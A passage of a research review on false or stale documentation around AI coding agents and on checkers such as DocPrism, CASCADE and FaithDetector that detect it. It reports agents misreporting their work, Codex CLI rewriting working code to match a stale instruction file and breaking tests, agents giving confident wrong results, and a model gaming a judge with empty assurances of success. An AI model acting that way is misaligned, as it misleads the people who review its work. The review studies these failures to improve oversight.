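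Stated distrust might not affect decisions much either. Most respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey reported lower trust in AI-authored PRs, yet an AI label made no clear difference to the decisions of the 385 developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Both results can be right, because the survey asked about whole PRs, so respondents could also have been thinking of the missing author, the size of the change and their past experience with agents, whereas the experiment changed only a label on a small revision.

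Public repositories can't answer this question, because they record what reviewers do but not how carefully they read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review agents' PRs, counts a PR without comments as unreviewed, even though someone may have read it carefully and approved it without commenting. The study also doesn't measure whether reviews were effective. The records may also become less complete, because some developers now review changes inside their conversations with agents, which leaves no comments on a PR, as Treude and Baltes note in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

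### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given reviewers real pull requests written by agents, varied whether the descriptions were true, and counted the defects that reviewers missed. Treude and Baltes plan a similar study, in which developers will review agents' changes with the diff alone, with the prompt that produced the change, with a short summary of the reasons for it, or with the full session record. They will measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and time. The study should show whether a summary helps, but the plan doesn't include false summaries.

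The missing experiment would keep the code the same and change only the description. Suppose that an agent has to make the shop's program return `None` for missing customers. It fixes the account page, but it also rewrites the invoice export, which still raises a `KeyError`. Different reviewers would receive the same diff with one of these texts:

| Version | Description |
|---|---|
| None | Only the PR's title |
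| Accurate | "Missing customers now return None on the account page. The rewritten invoice export still raises KeyError." |
| Omission | "Missing customers now return None on the account page." |
| False claim | "Missing customers now return None on the account page and in the rewritten invoice export." |

The accurate description reveals the defect, so the most informative comparison is between the false claim and no description. If reviewers miss more defects with the false claim, they would have been better off without any text. Comparing the false claim with a description that doesn't mention the export would show whether false assurance does more harm than omission.

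The researchers would need real agent PRs with defects that somebody later confirmed. They would also need sound PRs, since otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Most of the PRs should be sound and have accurate descriptions. If half the descriptions were false, participants would soon stop believing any of them and review more carefully than reviewers usually do.

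Each PR should appear with all four versions, but no reviewer should see the same PR twice. Reviewers should be able to run the code, and should either know the project already or have time to learn it first. They should find out only afterwards that some descriptions were false. A defect should count as found only if the reviewer identifies it, because someone might reject the shop's PR over a badly named variable and never notice the export. Recording which files reviewers open would help explain the results. If those given the version with the omission never open the export, the text has misdirected their attention. If those given the false claim open it and still miss the error, the text has probably affected how they read the code.

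The amount of reviewer time needed may be one reason that nobody has done this. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the defects without a description and 30% with a false one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 93 judgements of defective PRs for each of the four versions, or 372 in all. If each person reviewed four defective PRs and eight sound ones, the study would need 93 people, each working for three hours at 15 minutes a PR. If the false description reduced detection only to 40%, the study would need almost 390 people. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because judgements by the same person or about the same PR are not independent.

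An easier start would be to add a false version and an incomplete version of the summary to the experiment that Treude and Baltes already plan. Researchers could then pair the full-record condition with the false summary to test whether reviewers look for evidence against a claim when they have access to it.

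## AI readers: what happens when agents rely on wrong text

AI systems now read much of the text that agents write. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22–29% of active GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by early 2026. An agent has no memory of earlier sessions, so it learns how a project works from the code, the comments and the instruction file. Models also review changes, sometimes before any person does.

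False text can shape changes to the code long after it is merged. Suppose `credit_limit` raises a `KeyError` for missing customers, but its docstring still describes it as returning `None`. An agent building an invoice page reads the docstring, writes code that checks for `None`, and adds a comment repeating the claim, so the next agent finds two texts that agree. An AI reviewer might notice the problem by reading the function, unless it tends to miss the same errors as the author or also trusts the docstring.

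### False comments beside working code

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how easily false comments mislead models. They used 1,279 questions that each give a short Python function and an input and ask what the function returns. They then added comments that contradicted the code. Python ignores comments, so the right answers stayed the same.

Some comments were false descriptions, for example that a loop was redundant. Others stated a plausible but wrong answer. This function, condensed and with its variables renamed, finds the longest run of numbers that goes up by one, down by one, and so on:

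```python
def longest_zigzag(nums):
    best = -1
    for start in range(len(nums)):
        step = 1
        for end in range(start + 1, len(nums)):
            if nums[end] - nums[end - 1] != step:
                break
            best = max(best, end - start + 1)
            step = -step
    return best  # The return value is 3
```

For the list `[2, 3, 4, 3, 4]`, the correct answer is 4, because the last four numbers fit the pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked through the loops correctly and reached 4, but gave 3 as its final answer. In another case, GPT-4o worked out the right contents of a dictionary but then accepted a false comment saying that the step adding them had no effect. Its written reasoning never mentioned the comments, so a person reading it would not have known where the error came from.

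The table shows the average loss of accuracy, counting every question equally.

| Models | Accuracy without false comments | Loss from false descriptions (points) | Loss from a wrong answer in a comment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 models, answering at once | 57.4% | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| The same 17, reasoning step by step | 77.6% | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 98.1% | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.8% | 4.3 | 18.8 |
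| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.4% | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Reasoning usually helped models resist wrong answers in comments, but OpenAI's o3-mini lost more accuracy to them when it reasoned for longer. Alibaba's QwQ-32B resisted them well on average, but on four questions it reached the right answer, detected the conflict with the comment, and rechecked its work until its output was almost entirely the word "Hmm".

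Asking models to ignore the comments helped only partly. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 scored 92.1% on the harder questions. Its score fell to 70.2% when Lam and colleagues added false descriptions, and rose to 82.1% when they also told it to disregard comments. A simple program could solve the problem completely by deleting the comments, but an AI reviewer would then lose evidence of what the author intended.

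The newest of these models date from early 2025. In the test, larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, so today's models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. A coding agent can also run a short function instead of predicting its result. In a different task, tested in 2026, Claude Code had to follow either an instruction file or the code that contradicted it. It pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, which suggests that some current agents rarely overlook a contradiction, but it still usually followed the file.

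### Wrong comments and missing ones

Models seem to cope better with no comment than with a false one. Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025), in *Inside Out*, summarise an experiment in which Macke and Doyle had models write unit tests. Incorrect comments made the models perform substantially worse, while missing or incomplete ones had a relatively small effect. (The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment did worst with incomplete comments.)

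When a comment is missing, a model can still read the code, which may be why so little is lost. Missing text does more damage when it held something the code doesn't contain. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built tasks that depended on eight values, each stored in its own file, and removed some of the values. In the typical run, each missing value caused exactly the four tests that relied on it to fail.

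When all eight were missing, Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight of its runs. GPT-5, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, never reported it and delivered a confident but wrong result each time. Agents reported being stuck in 17 of 46 runs across six combinations of model and software.

### Tracing a conflict inside a model

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, looked inside four small open models to find where a false word has its effect. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions. In one version the text and code agreed, in another they had changed the text, and in the third they had changed the code. One conflict looked roughly like this:

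```python
def compute(n):
    # Return True if n is odd.
    return n % 2 == 0
```

The code returns `True` for even numbers. When asked for the result of `compute(4)`, a model that follows the code will answer `True`, and one that follows the comment will answer `False`. Across the four models, conflicts lowered accuracy by an average of 39.7 percentage points. That drop is probably far larger than an ordinary false comment would cause, because the researchers kept only conflicts that affected at least one of the models.

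They then used activation patching. A model processes its input in layers, and each layer updates an internal state for every word or symbol. The researchers saved these states from a run in which the comment correctly read "even". They then ran the version with "odd", replaced one state with its saved counterpart, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the right answer. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the preference returned to its level with the correct comment. If the model favoured `True` by 4 points with the correct comment and `False` by 2 with the wrong one, the gap would be six points. A patch that left it favouring `True` by 1 would close half of that gap and score 0.5.

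Patching the changed word scored about 1 in the early layers, and patching the last position scored about 1 in the late layers. Both results are unsurprising, because an early patch to the only word that differs nearly restores the original input, and a late patch to the last position nearly copies the original answer.

In the middle layers, patching a few other symbols moved the answer about halfway, with a median score of 0.52. In the odd-and-even example, one of those symbols was the `0` in the code. So by this point, some of the comment's influence had reached the model's representation of the code itself. This may help explain why telling a model to ignore comments works poorly, although Abdelsalam and colleagues did not test that.

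The conflicts also affected the unit tests that the models wrote. Depending on the model and type of conflict, 18–42% of the checks expected the result that the text implied instead of the one the code produced. The researchers counted these as errors because they treated the code as correct. But if the comment states what the user wanted and the code has a bug, a test that follows the comment is right, and its failure exposes the bug. The tests that passed under both interpretations (up to 15%) are less useful because they don't reveal the conflict.

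### How often instruction files go stale

A false comment in a code file affects agents that open that file, but many coding agents load the instruction file at the start of every session. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give an example from Supabase, which makes database software. After Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file still listed version 18 for 13 days and included an instruction to avoid the newer style.

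Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, found signs of stale references in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Their checker searches instruction files for words that look like the names of functions, files or other pieces of code. It flags any name that was in the code at the instruction file's first commit but is no longer there.

It flagged 230 of 18,048 references, or 1.27%. The share of repositories affected is much higher, at 23.0%, because one flag is enough to count a repository, and the median affected repository had only one. One of the researchers inspected 50 flags and found that 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and six were unclear, so some of the repositories counted may have no real error. The method also misses references added after the file's first version, so the true share could be higher or lower.

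Ghimire and Damian counted only claims about where files and folders are. They tracked 44,732 claims that were true when written, for a median of 1.7 months. Moved or deleted files made 1,151 of them (2.6%) false, and 12% of projects had at least one claim go stale this way. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale claims, usually in the same commit that moved the code. At the end of the study, 6.8% of projects still had a stale claim.

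The 23.0% figure counts many kinds of names, but only those still in the file, while the 12% figure counts only paths, but includes errors that somebody had already fixed. The follow-up was also short, and more claims would have gone stale over a year.

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, found a still higher rate in 452 of GitHub's most popular repositories. In the median instruction file that named any paths, 9.5–22% of those paths were missing. But a missing path may be an example, or may point to a file that the program creates later. When Ghimire and Damian checked a sample of missing paths by hand, only 42% were real errors, which implies that about 2.2% of all path claims were wrong. Slightly more than half of those had been wrong from the start.

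### A path that no longer exists

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested how stale lines in instruction files affect agents. The researchers took three such lines from real projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix small bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Subject of the line | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
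|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

None of the tasks in the last row needed the code in question, so the zeros are not evidence that agents ignore stale locations. After the researchers removed the line about adding a component, some agents still guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. Correcting the line worked better than deleting it.

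The agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs. A wrong path does little lasting harm because the agent soon finds nothing there and can search for the right one. Of the 133 runs that used a stale path, 130 recovered, typically within two further steps. The clearest increase in steps was for Sonnet with the stale test command, from 5.8 to about 7.8, and even that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

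The failure was not always obvious, though. The test command named a folder that had moved, and agents ran it in a form like this:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail -5
```

The command used `pytest` to run the tests and `tail` to shorten the output. `pytest` could not find the folder and stopped with an error. But the system reports the result of the last program in the chain, and `tail` had worked, so the command appeared to succeed. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check after the fix ran no tests. The printed output showed this, and Sonnet went on to run the right tests in every case. An automatic monitor that only looked for a successful test command would have missed the failure.

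Only 21 of the agents' 133 final reports told the user about the stale line, and none suggested correcting it. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Sonnet mentioned the stale test folder in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the faulty function, but in none of 20 when the bug report was vague. In the vague case, it usually ran into the bad command early, while reproducing the bug, and no longer mentioned the problem by the time it wrote its final report.

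The agent was asked to fix a bug, so it was reasonable not to edit the file. Its failure to report the wrong line is harder to defend, because the next agent will load the same line and the maintainer still won't know about it.

### A coding rule that the code contradicts

Following a stale coding rule may not cause an error. If the instruction file requires `print` but the project has moved to a logging system, code that uses `print` will still run. Mohammadi and colleagues set up conflicts between a written standard and existing code, and agents followed the standard on every disputed choice in all 39 trials. The agents followed it even when it required worse code, such as storing money as decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors.

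In a further test, the existing code always used the better form. Agents used it in 100% of their choices when the written standard matched the code, in 33% when there was no standard and they had to infer the convention from the code, and in 0% when the standard required the worse form. Deleting a wrong rule would therefore help, but agents would still often get the convention wrong.

Xu and Wu ran a larger experiment with 40 small Python projects. In each project, the instruction file specified one set of conventions while the code used another. Each convention was in the file for some projects and in the code for others, so a model's bias toward certain conventions could not explain the result. Agents adding a feature followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

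The two agents handled the conflict differently. Claude Code nearly always followed the file and told the user about the conflict, which is a defensible way to treat an explicit instruction. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 others, it rewrote existing code to match the stale file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

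### Giving the code precedence

Xu and Wu then told the agents to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to list every disagreement in their final reply. They put this instruction, a single sentence, in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, Codex CLI stopped rewriting old code, and every test passed.

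Their explanation is that agents receive the instruction file as an instruction but see the code only as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a malicious web page cannot take control of an agent. The new sentence is also an instruction, so it can give the code more authority. The results fit this explanation, but a clear order to prefer the code might work no matter why agents followed the file in the first place. Giving agents the file's contents through a tool would test the explanation more directly.

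The bigger difficulty is that in all 40 projects the file was out of date and the code was right. In real projects, the file can also be right and the code wrong. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day the rule was written. Usually the offending code was older than the instruction file. Some of these rules describe a change that the team is still making. One file told agents not to use a library called MUI because the team was removing it, while the code still imported it in 132 places. The number later fell to 74, so the team was in fact removing it. An agent told to follow the existing code could take those imports as the convention and add more.

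Asking agents to report every disagreement, without telling them which side to follow, would avoid this risk by letting a person decide. Xu and Wu did not test that half of the sentence alone, and the agent would still have to choose a side until the person decided. Teams can reduce the ambiguity by describing the state of the change in the rule, for example: "We are replacing MUI. Old files still import it, but new code must not."

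## Automatic checkers: how they work and how accurate they are

Somebody has to notice that the documentation and the code disagree before anyone can decide which is right. Comparing them by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs that look for disagreements automatically. They usually judge these checkers by precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real errors that set off an alarm. Either figure can mislead on its own; for example, a checker that flags everything has perfect recall.

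### Comparing documentation with code

iComment, from 2007, could check only comments about locks and function calls. Language models can read any comment, but they object to almost everything. When Xu and colleagues asked Meta's LLaMA 3.1 to find inconsistencies between functions and their documentation, it flagged more than 90% of the functions. Many of its complaints were that the documentation left out some detail of the code, which is normal for documentation.

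Telling the model not to report omissions didn't help. In a test on 52 functions, it still flagged 98% of them. DocPrism, the checker Xu and colleagues built, has the model fill in a form with separate questions about features the code lacks, statements the code contradicts, and code the documentation omits. A program then discards the answers to the last question. This cut the share of flagged functions to 14% in the small test. On the 1,991 functions behind the 11% estimate of false documentation, DocPrism flagged 17%.

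DocPrism was right about 63% of the functions it flagged in the larger set. About a third of its false alarms arose because it checks one function at a time. In one case, a function was documented as printing bug information, and it did so by calling another function named `info`. The model didn't have the code for `info`, so it reported a possible mismatch. Recall is much less certain. Xu and colleagues measured it on code as it stands in real projects only in the small test. Their accuracy figures for that test imply that DocPrism caught five of six functions with false documentation, but they report a lower recall, 0.71. On a widely used Java dataset, whose labels are often wrong, recall was 0.59.

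CCISolver, by Zhong and colleagues, checks comments when someone changes the code. A small trained model takes the old comment and the code change and predicts whether the change has made the comment false. If so, a larger model rewrites the comment. The small model reached 89.84% precision and 89.25% recall, and two of the researchers judged 65% of the rewritten comments successful. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) later reported better results on the same test with another small model, which received the deleted and added code separately.

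CCISolver scored far higher than DocPrism, but on an easier test. Zhong and colleagues kept only the inconsistent examples that at least two of three language models agreed were inconsistent, which probably removed many difficult cases. Inconsistent examples also made up half of the test. If only one change in ten made a comment false, about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Checkers can also perform much worse on ordinary code. Xu and colleagues tested an earlier checker, C4RLLaMA, on the dataset from which Zhong and colleagues built their own dataset, and found a precision of 0.83 in a hand-checked sample. When they ran it on 500 Java functions taken unaltered from projects, it flagged every one, and its precision in another sample was 0.08. DocPrism's precision fell less, from 0.78 to 0.58.

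CCISolver also repairs inconsistencies by rewriting the comment, on the assumption that the comment is wrong. If the code change was the mistake, the rewrite removes the evidence of it. DocPrism highlights the conflicting lines and lets the developer decide which to change.

### Turning documentation into tests

Reading a function isn't always enough to check its documentation. One text-matching function in Apache Commons Lang, a Java library, was documented as ignoring capitalization. It was actually case-sensitive, but the comparison happened several calls deeper in the code. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka et al., 2026) reports that a small OpenAI model usually answered no when asked whether this function contained an inconsistency.

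CASCADE, their checker, runs the code. It works on Java, C# and Rust, but the method is easy to follow with the Python function `credit_limit`, whose docstring promises `None` for a missing customer although the code raises a `KeyError`:

1. A language model turns the documentation into a list of behaviours to test, such as "if the customer has no entry, return None".
2. The model writes a test for each behaviour, for example `assert credit_limit({"Ada": 500}, "Bo") is None`.
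3. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, it reports nothing. Here the test fails.
4. The test itself may be wrong, so the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation, without seeing the old function's body. It might write `return limits.get(customer)`.
5. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version and compares the results.

| Existing code | New code | What CASCADE concludes |
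|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The existing code probably contradicts the documentation |
| Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong, so CASCADE ignores it |
| Passes | Passes | The test reveals no inconsistency |
| Passes | Fails | The new code is unreliable, so CASCADE reports nothing about this function |

CASCADE raises an alarm only if at least one test changes from failing to passing and none changes from passing to failing.

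Kiecker and colleagues tried this on 71 documentation errors that developers had later corrected, and on the 71 corrected versions. The tests alone found 41 errors and raised 27 false alarms. Adding the second version of the code cut the false alarms to two but reduced the errors found to 15, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. CASCADE misses about four errors in five, mostly because the generated tests don't compile or don't cover the relevant case. Asking the same model directly gave a precision of only 0.53 to 0.59.

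Kiecker and colleagues also ran versions of CASCADE on current open-source projects. It raised 74 alarms in the nine projects for which they list results, and 30 of the alarms were right. They considered 17 of those 30 too minor to report. Ten of the 13 they did report now have fixes.

Some of those errors were in the code. According to its documentation, Bogus, a C# library that generates fake data, could produce a random number between any two limits, but the function crashed when the lower limit was very high. The documentation described what users would want, so the test's ability to expose the bug is an advantage over a tool that simply rewrites the documentation to match the code.

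### Comparing commit messages with diffs

A commit message describes a change, so a checker has to compare it with the diff. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this. They started with 50,000 real commits from Apache projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify the messages in seven ways, such as changing a file name or mentioning a change nobody had made.

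Some of the altered messages were still true. To remove those, the researchers had Claude write its own message from each diff, and kept an altered message only if Claude's version agreed with the original and disagreed with the alteration. They filtered the original messages in a similar way. This left 19,967 false messages and 32,160 true ones. The researchers checked 700 of the false messages by hand and found that 694 really were false.

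Six open models then judged each message. On average they caught 63.8% of the false messages and wrongly flagged about 14% of the true ones. (The paper's abstract swaps the detection rates for true and false messages, but its results by type of error fit only the rates given here.) Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caught the most false messages.

| What the false message got wrong | Caught, average of six models | Caught by Kimi-K2 |
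|---|---|---|
| Name of a file | 73% | 91% |
| Part of the program affected | 69% | 92% |
| Claimed an extra change | 66% | 94% |
| Type of operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 66% | 82% |
| Left out a significant change | 64% | 85% |
| Name of a function | 61% | 82% |
| Purpose of the change | 47% | 67% |

False statements of purpose were the hardest to catch, partly because a diff often doesn't show why the code was changed. In one example, a developer removed a debugging line because it could cause a fault, but the falsified commit message gave better monitoring as the reason. Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and 20 extra lines of surrounding code all failed to help the models catch it. A checker would need the bug report or the conversation behind the change.

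The results are more encouraging for extra changes, where a message claims work that was never done. Kimi-K2 caught 94% of these, including false claims about behaviour that a score based on file types would miss. This matters because such claims were the most common mismatch Gong and colleagues found when they read agents' PR descriptions. But the test probably overstates the models' accuracy, because its filter kept only messages that Claude could already identify as false.

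When Zhang and colleagues asked Kimi-K2 to reason in steps, it caught 92% of false messages, up from 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 22% of true messages, up from 17%.

### Comparing work reports with transcripts

To check a report of work, a checker needs the transcript of that work. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a complete report with the transcript of the work that preceded it. It picks out each claim that the transcript could support or contradict, looks for the relevant evidence, and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, with a reason.

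The checker's instructions are based on the kinds of error the researchers had found in other sessions. For example, it checks whether a test result belongs to the version named in the report, and whether work reported as "done" includes everything the user asked for. Its input ends with the report, so a user's later complaint can't reveal the answer.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods against their own annotations of 2,356 claims in 409 reports.

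| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.24% | 4.17% |

FaithDetector caught the false claim of "infinite scroll" that the plain request missed. But it sometimes required too much evidence. It flagged the claim about `npm install` because the agent never checked for the file, although the researchers had accepted that claim.

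The false alarms would be manageable in practice, at roughly one for every ten reports. The absence of an alarm is also informative, because about one claim in five was unfaithful overall, compared with only about one in 30 of the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the list of error types, because FaithDetector also had to judge claims one by one, while a model given the plain request could stop after finding the most obvious problem. The test left out claims that the annotators couldn't settle from the records. A checker in everyday use would have to process those claims too, and nobody knows how many alarms it would raise about them.

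### When errors are rare

Precision depends on how common errors are. If a share *p* of claims is unfaithful, *r* is the checker's recall and *f* is the share of faithful claims that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If FaithDetector checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unfaithful, it catches about 87 of those and wrongly flags about 20 of the 900 faithful ones, so 81% of its flags are correct. If only 20 claims are unfaithful, it catches about 17 and wrongly flags about 22 faithful ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct.

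| Share of claims that are unfaithful | FaithDetector's alarms that are right | Plain request's alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| About 20%, as in the test | 91% | 79% |
| 10% | 81% | 61% |
| 2% | 44% | 23% |

In the last two rows, recall and the false-alarm rate are assumed to stay the same, but they may not. If agents stop making obvious false claims, the remaining ones will probably be harder to catch, and recall will fall.

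Kiecker and colleagues saw this effect when they tested CASCADE. Its precision fell from 0.88 to 0.39 when they added functions so that one in ten was inconsistent with its documentation, instead of one in two. That is slightly worse than the formula predicts, because CASCADE raised false alarms at a higher rate on the added functions. But the researchers had assumed that these functions were correctly documented because nobody had changed them when fixing a nearby error. If about one function in ten has false documentation, as DocPrism's results suggest, some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

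The effect is strongest for commit messages. If one message in 20 were false, only about a fifth of the alarms from the average model in Zhang and colleagues' test would be correct.

A checker with 44% precision can still be useful. In the example with 20 unfaithful claims, a reviewer could find 17 of them by checking 39 alarms instead of 1,000 claims. But people may stop reading the alarms if too many are false. Kiecker and colleagues accepted such low recall for this reason, citing research showing that false alarms put developers off similar tools.

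### Examples and specifications that a computer can check

Authors can make some documentation checkable without a language model. Python's doctest tool runs examples written inside a docstring and compares the results with those the author gave:

```python
def credit_limit(limits, customer):
    """Return the customer's limit, or None if there is no entry.

    >>> credit_limit({"Ada": 500}, "Ada")
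    500
    >>> credit_limit({"Ada": 500}, "Bo") is None
    True
    """
    return limits[customer]
```

The first example passes and the second fails with a `KeyError`. If a project runs doctest on every change, a colleague who switches to square brackets will find out immediately that the example no longer works. Rust has a similar feature built in. These tools don't depend on interpreting prose, which a language model can get wrong.

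Tools like doctest run only the examples. The sentence above the examples applies to every missing customer, but the second example tests only one. Somebody could also update the examples and leave the sentence wrong, and doctest would still pass. Claims about speed, security or the reason for a decision are hard to check with examples.

A formal specification can cover every input. It states in logic what must be true of a function's result, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code always meets it. The specification could still disagree with the English docstring, so *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed comparing the code, specification and docstring with one another. A verifier checks the code against the specification. For the other comparisons, a language model recreates one item from another, and the system checks whether the new version is equivalent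 to the original. For instance, the model might write a new specification from the docstring alone. Clover accepts the program only if every comparison succeeds.

In a test on short textbook programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct ones and none of the incorrect ones. Those programs were far simpler than most commercial software, and the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. CASCADE uses a related idea but runs ordinary tests instead of proofs, which makes it easier to apply to existing projects, though tests cover only some inputs.

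None of these comparisons shows that the program does what the user wanted. For example, the shop owner wanted free delivery when customers pay more than £50, but the agent's code checked the basket's value before discounts. The docstring describes the code accurately, so DocPrism should find no conflict. CASCADE's tests come from the docstring, so they would pass. If an agent also wrote correct examples and a formal specification of the same rule, Clover could accept the code, docstring and specification.

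FaithDetector has an advantage here because the transcript includes the user's request. It can detect when an agent asked to change every control on a page changed only some of them. In the shop, though, the owner didn't specify whether discounts count. If the request had mentioned them, a checker might have caught the error. Without that detail, someone has to ask the owner, or the owner has to supply an example that includes a discount.

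### Whether a checker shares the author's errors

A model that both writes and checks a text may misunderstand something the same way both times. This happened with CASCADE, which treats the tests and the new code as two independent readings of the documentation even though one model writes both. When Kiecker and colleagues examined false alarms from the evaluation on corrected errors, they found that the tests and the new code relied on the same wrong assumption about something the documentation left unclear.

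In that case, the shared error caused a false alarm. When the author and the checker share an error, the checker is more likely to report nothing. Zietsman's small experiments with planted bugs gave mixed results on whether using a checker model from another company would help.

The objection is weaker when the checker has evidence that the author didn't produce. For the "healthy" service, any model could have compared the version in the status message with the one containing the fix, which takes care more than specialist knowledge. When a report blames a bug on a particular component, the checker has to judge whether the evidence supports that explanation, so a misunderstanding it shares with the author could do more harm.

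FaithDetector's results mostly show how well one company's model checks another's, because most of the data in SWE-chat comes from Claude Code and the checker uses an OpenAI model. FaithDetector might do worse on reports written by GPT-6 Astra itself. Researchers could find out by having several models write reports on the same tasks, having each model check all the reports, and comparing what they miss. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make its scores too high.

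If a company rewards an agent for reports that pass a particular checker, the agent may learn to write false claims that the checker misses, even if the two models are unrelated. Yang and colleagues describe a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates software environments learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. A judge model scored these predictions higher, though they were no more accurate. Companies could reduce this risk by keeping a separate checker that they never use in training.

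### Whether checkers help reviewers

The accuracy tests for these checkers compare alarms with labels but don't measure whether the alarms help reviewers make better decisions. Yang and colleagues state that FaithDetector's effect on the people who read reports is still untested.

CASCADE's ten fixes are the best practical evidence here, because maintainers corrected real errors. But the researchers had first filtered the 74 alarms by hand and passed on only the 13 they thought worth reporting. A maintainer who received all 74 might have reacted differently.

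*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday review. It tested a checker that compares an AI reviewer's comments with the diff to catch warnings with no basis in the code. On projects at the software company Atlassian, the best version had a precision and recall of about 0.85. On average, 67% of the checker's verdicts agreed with developers' reactions to the comments, such as a thumbs-up. Developers may sometimes approve of a plausible comment that is wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't show that they merged fewer defects.

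An alarm that points to a claim and the conflicting line in the record could save busy reviewers a long search. But alarms come with explanations written by a model, and in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, people followed an AI's recommendation more often when it came with reasons. A well-argued false alarm could therefore persuade a reviewer to reject good work. Reviewers might also check unflagged claims less carefully, even though FaithDetector missed 13% of the unfaithful claims.

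A trial could measure both effects by giving reviewers the same changes and reports with and without a checker's alarms. It would need to include some false alarms and some false claims that the checker missed. It would also need to count the defects reviewers found, the good changes they rejected and the time they spent.
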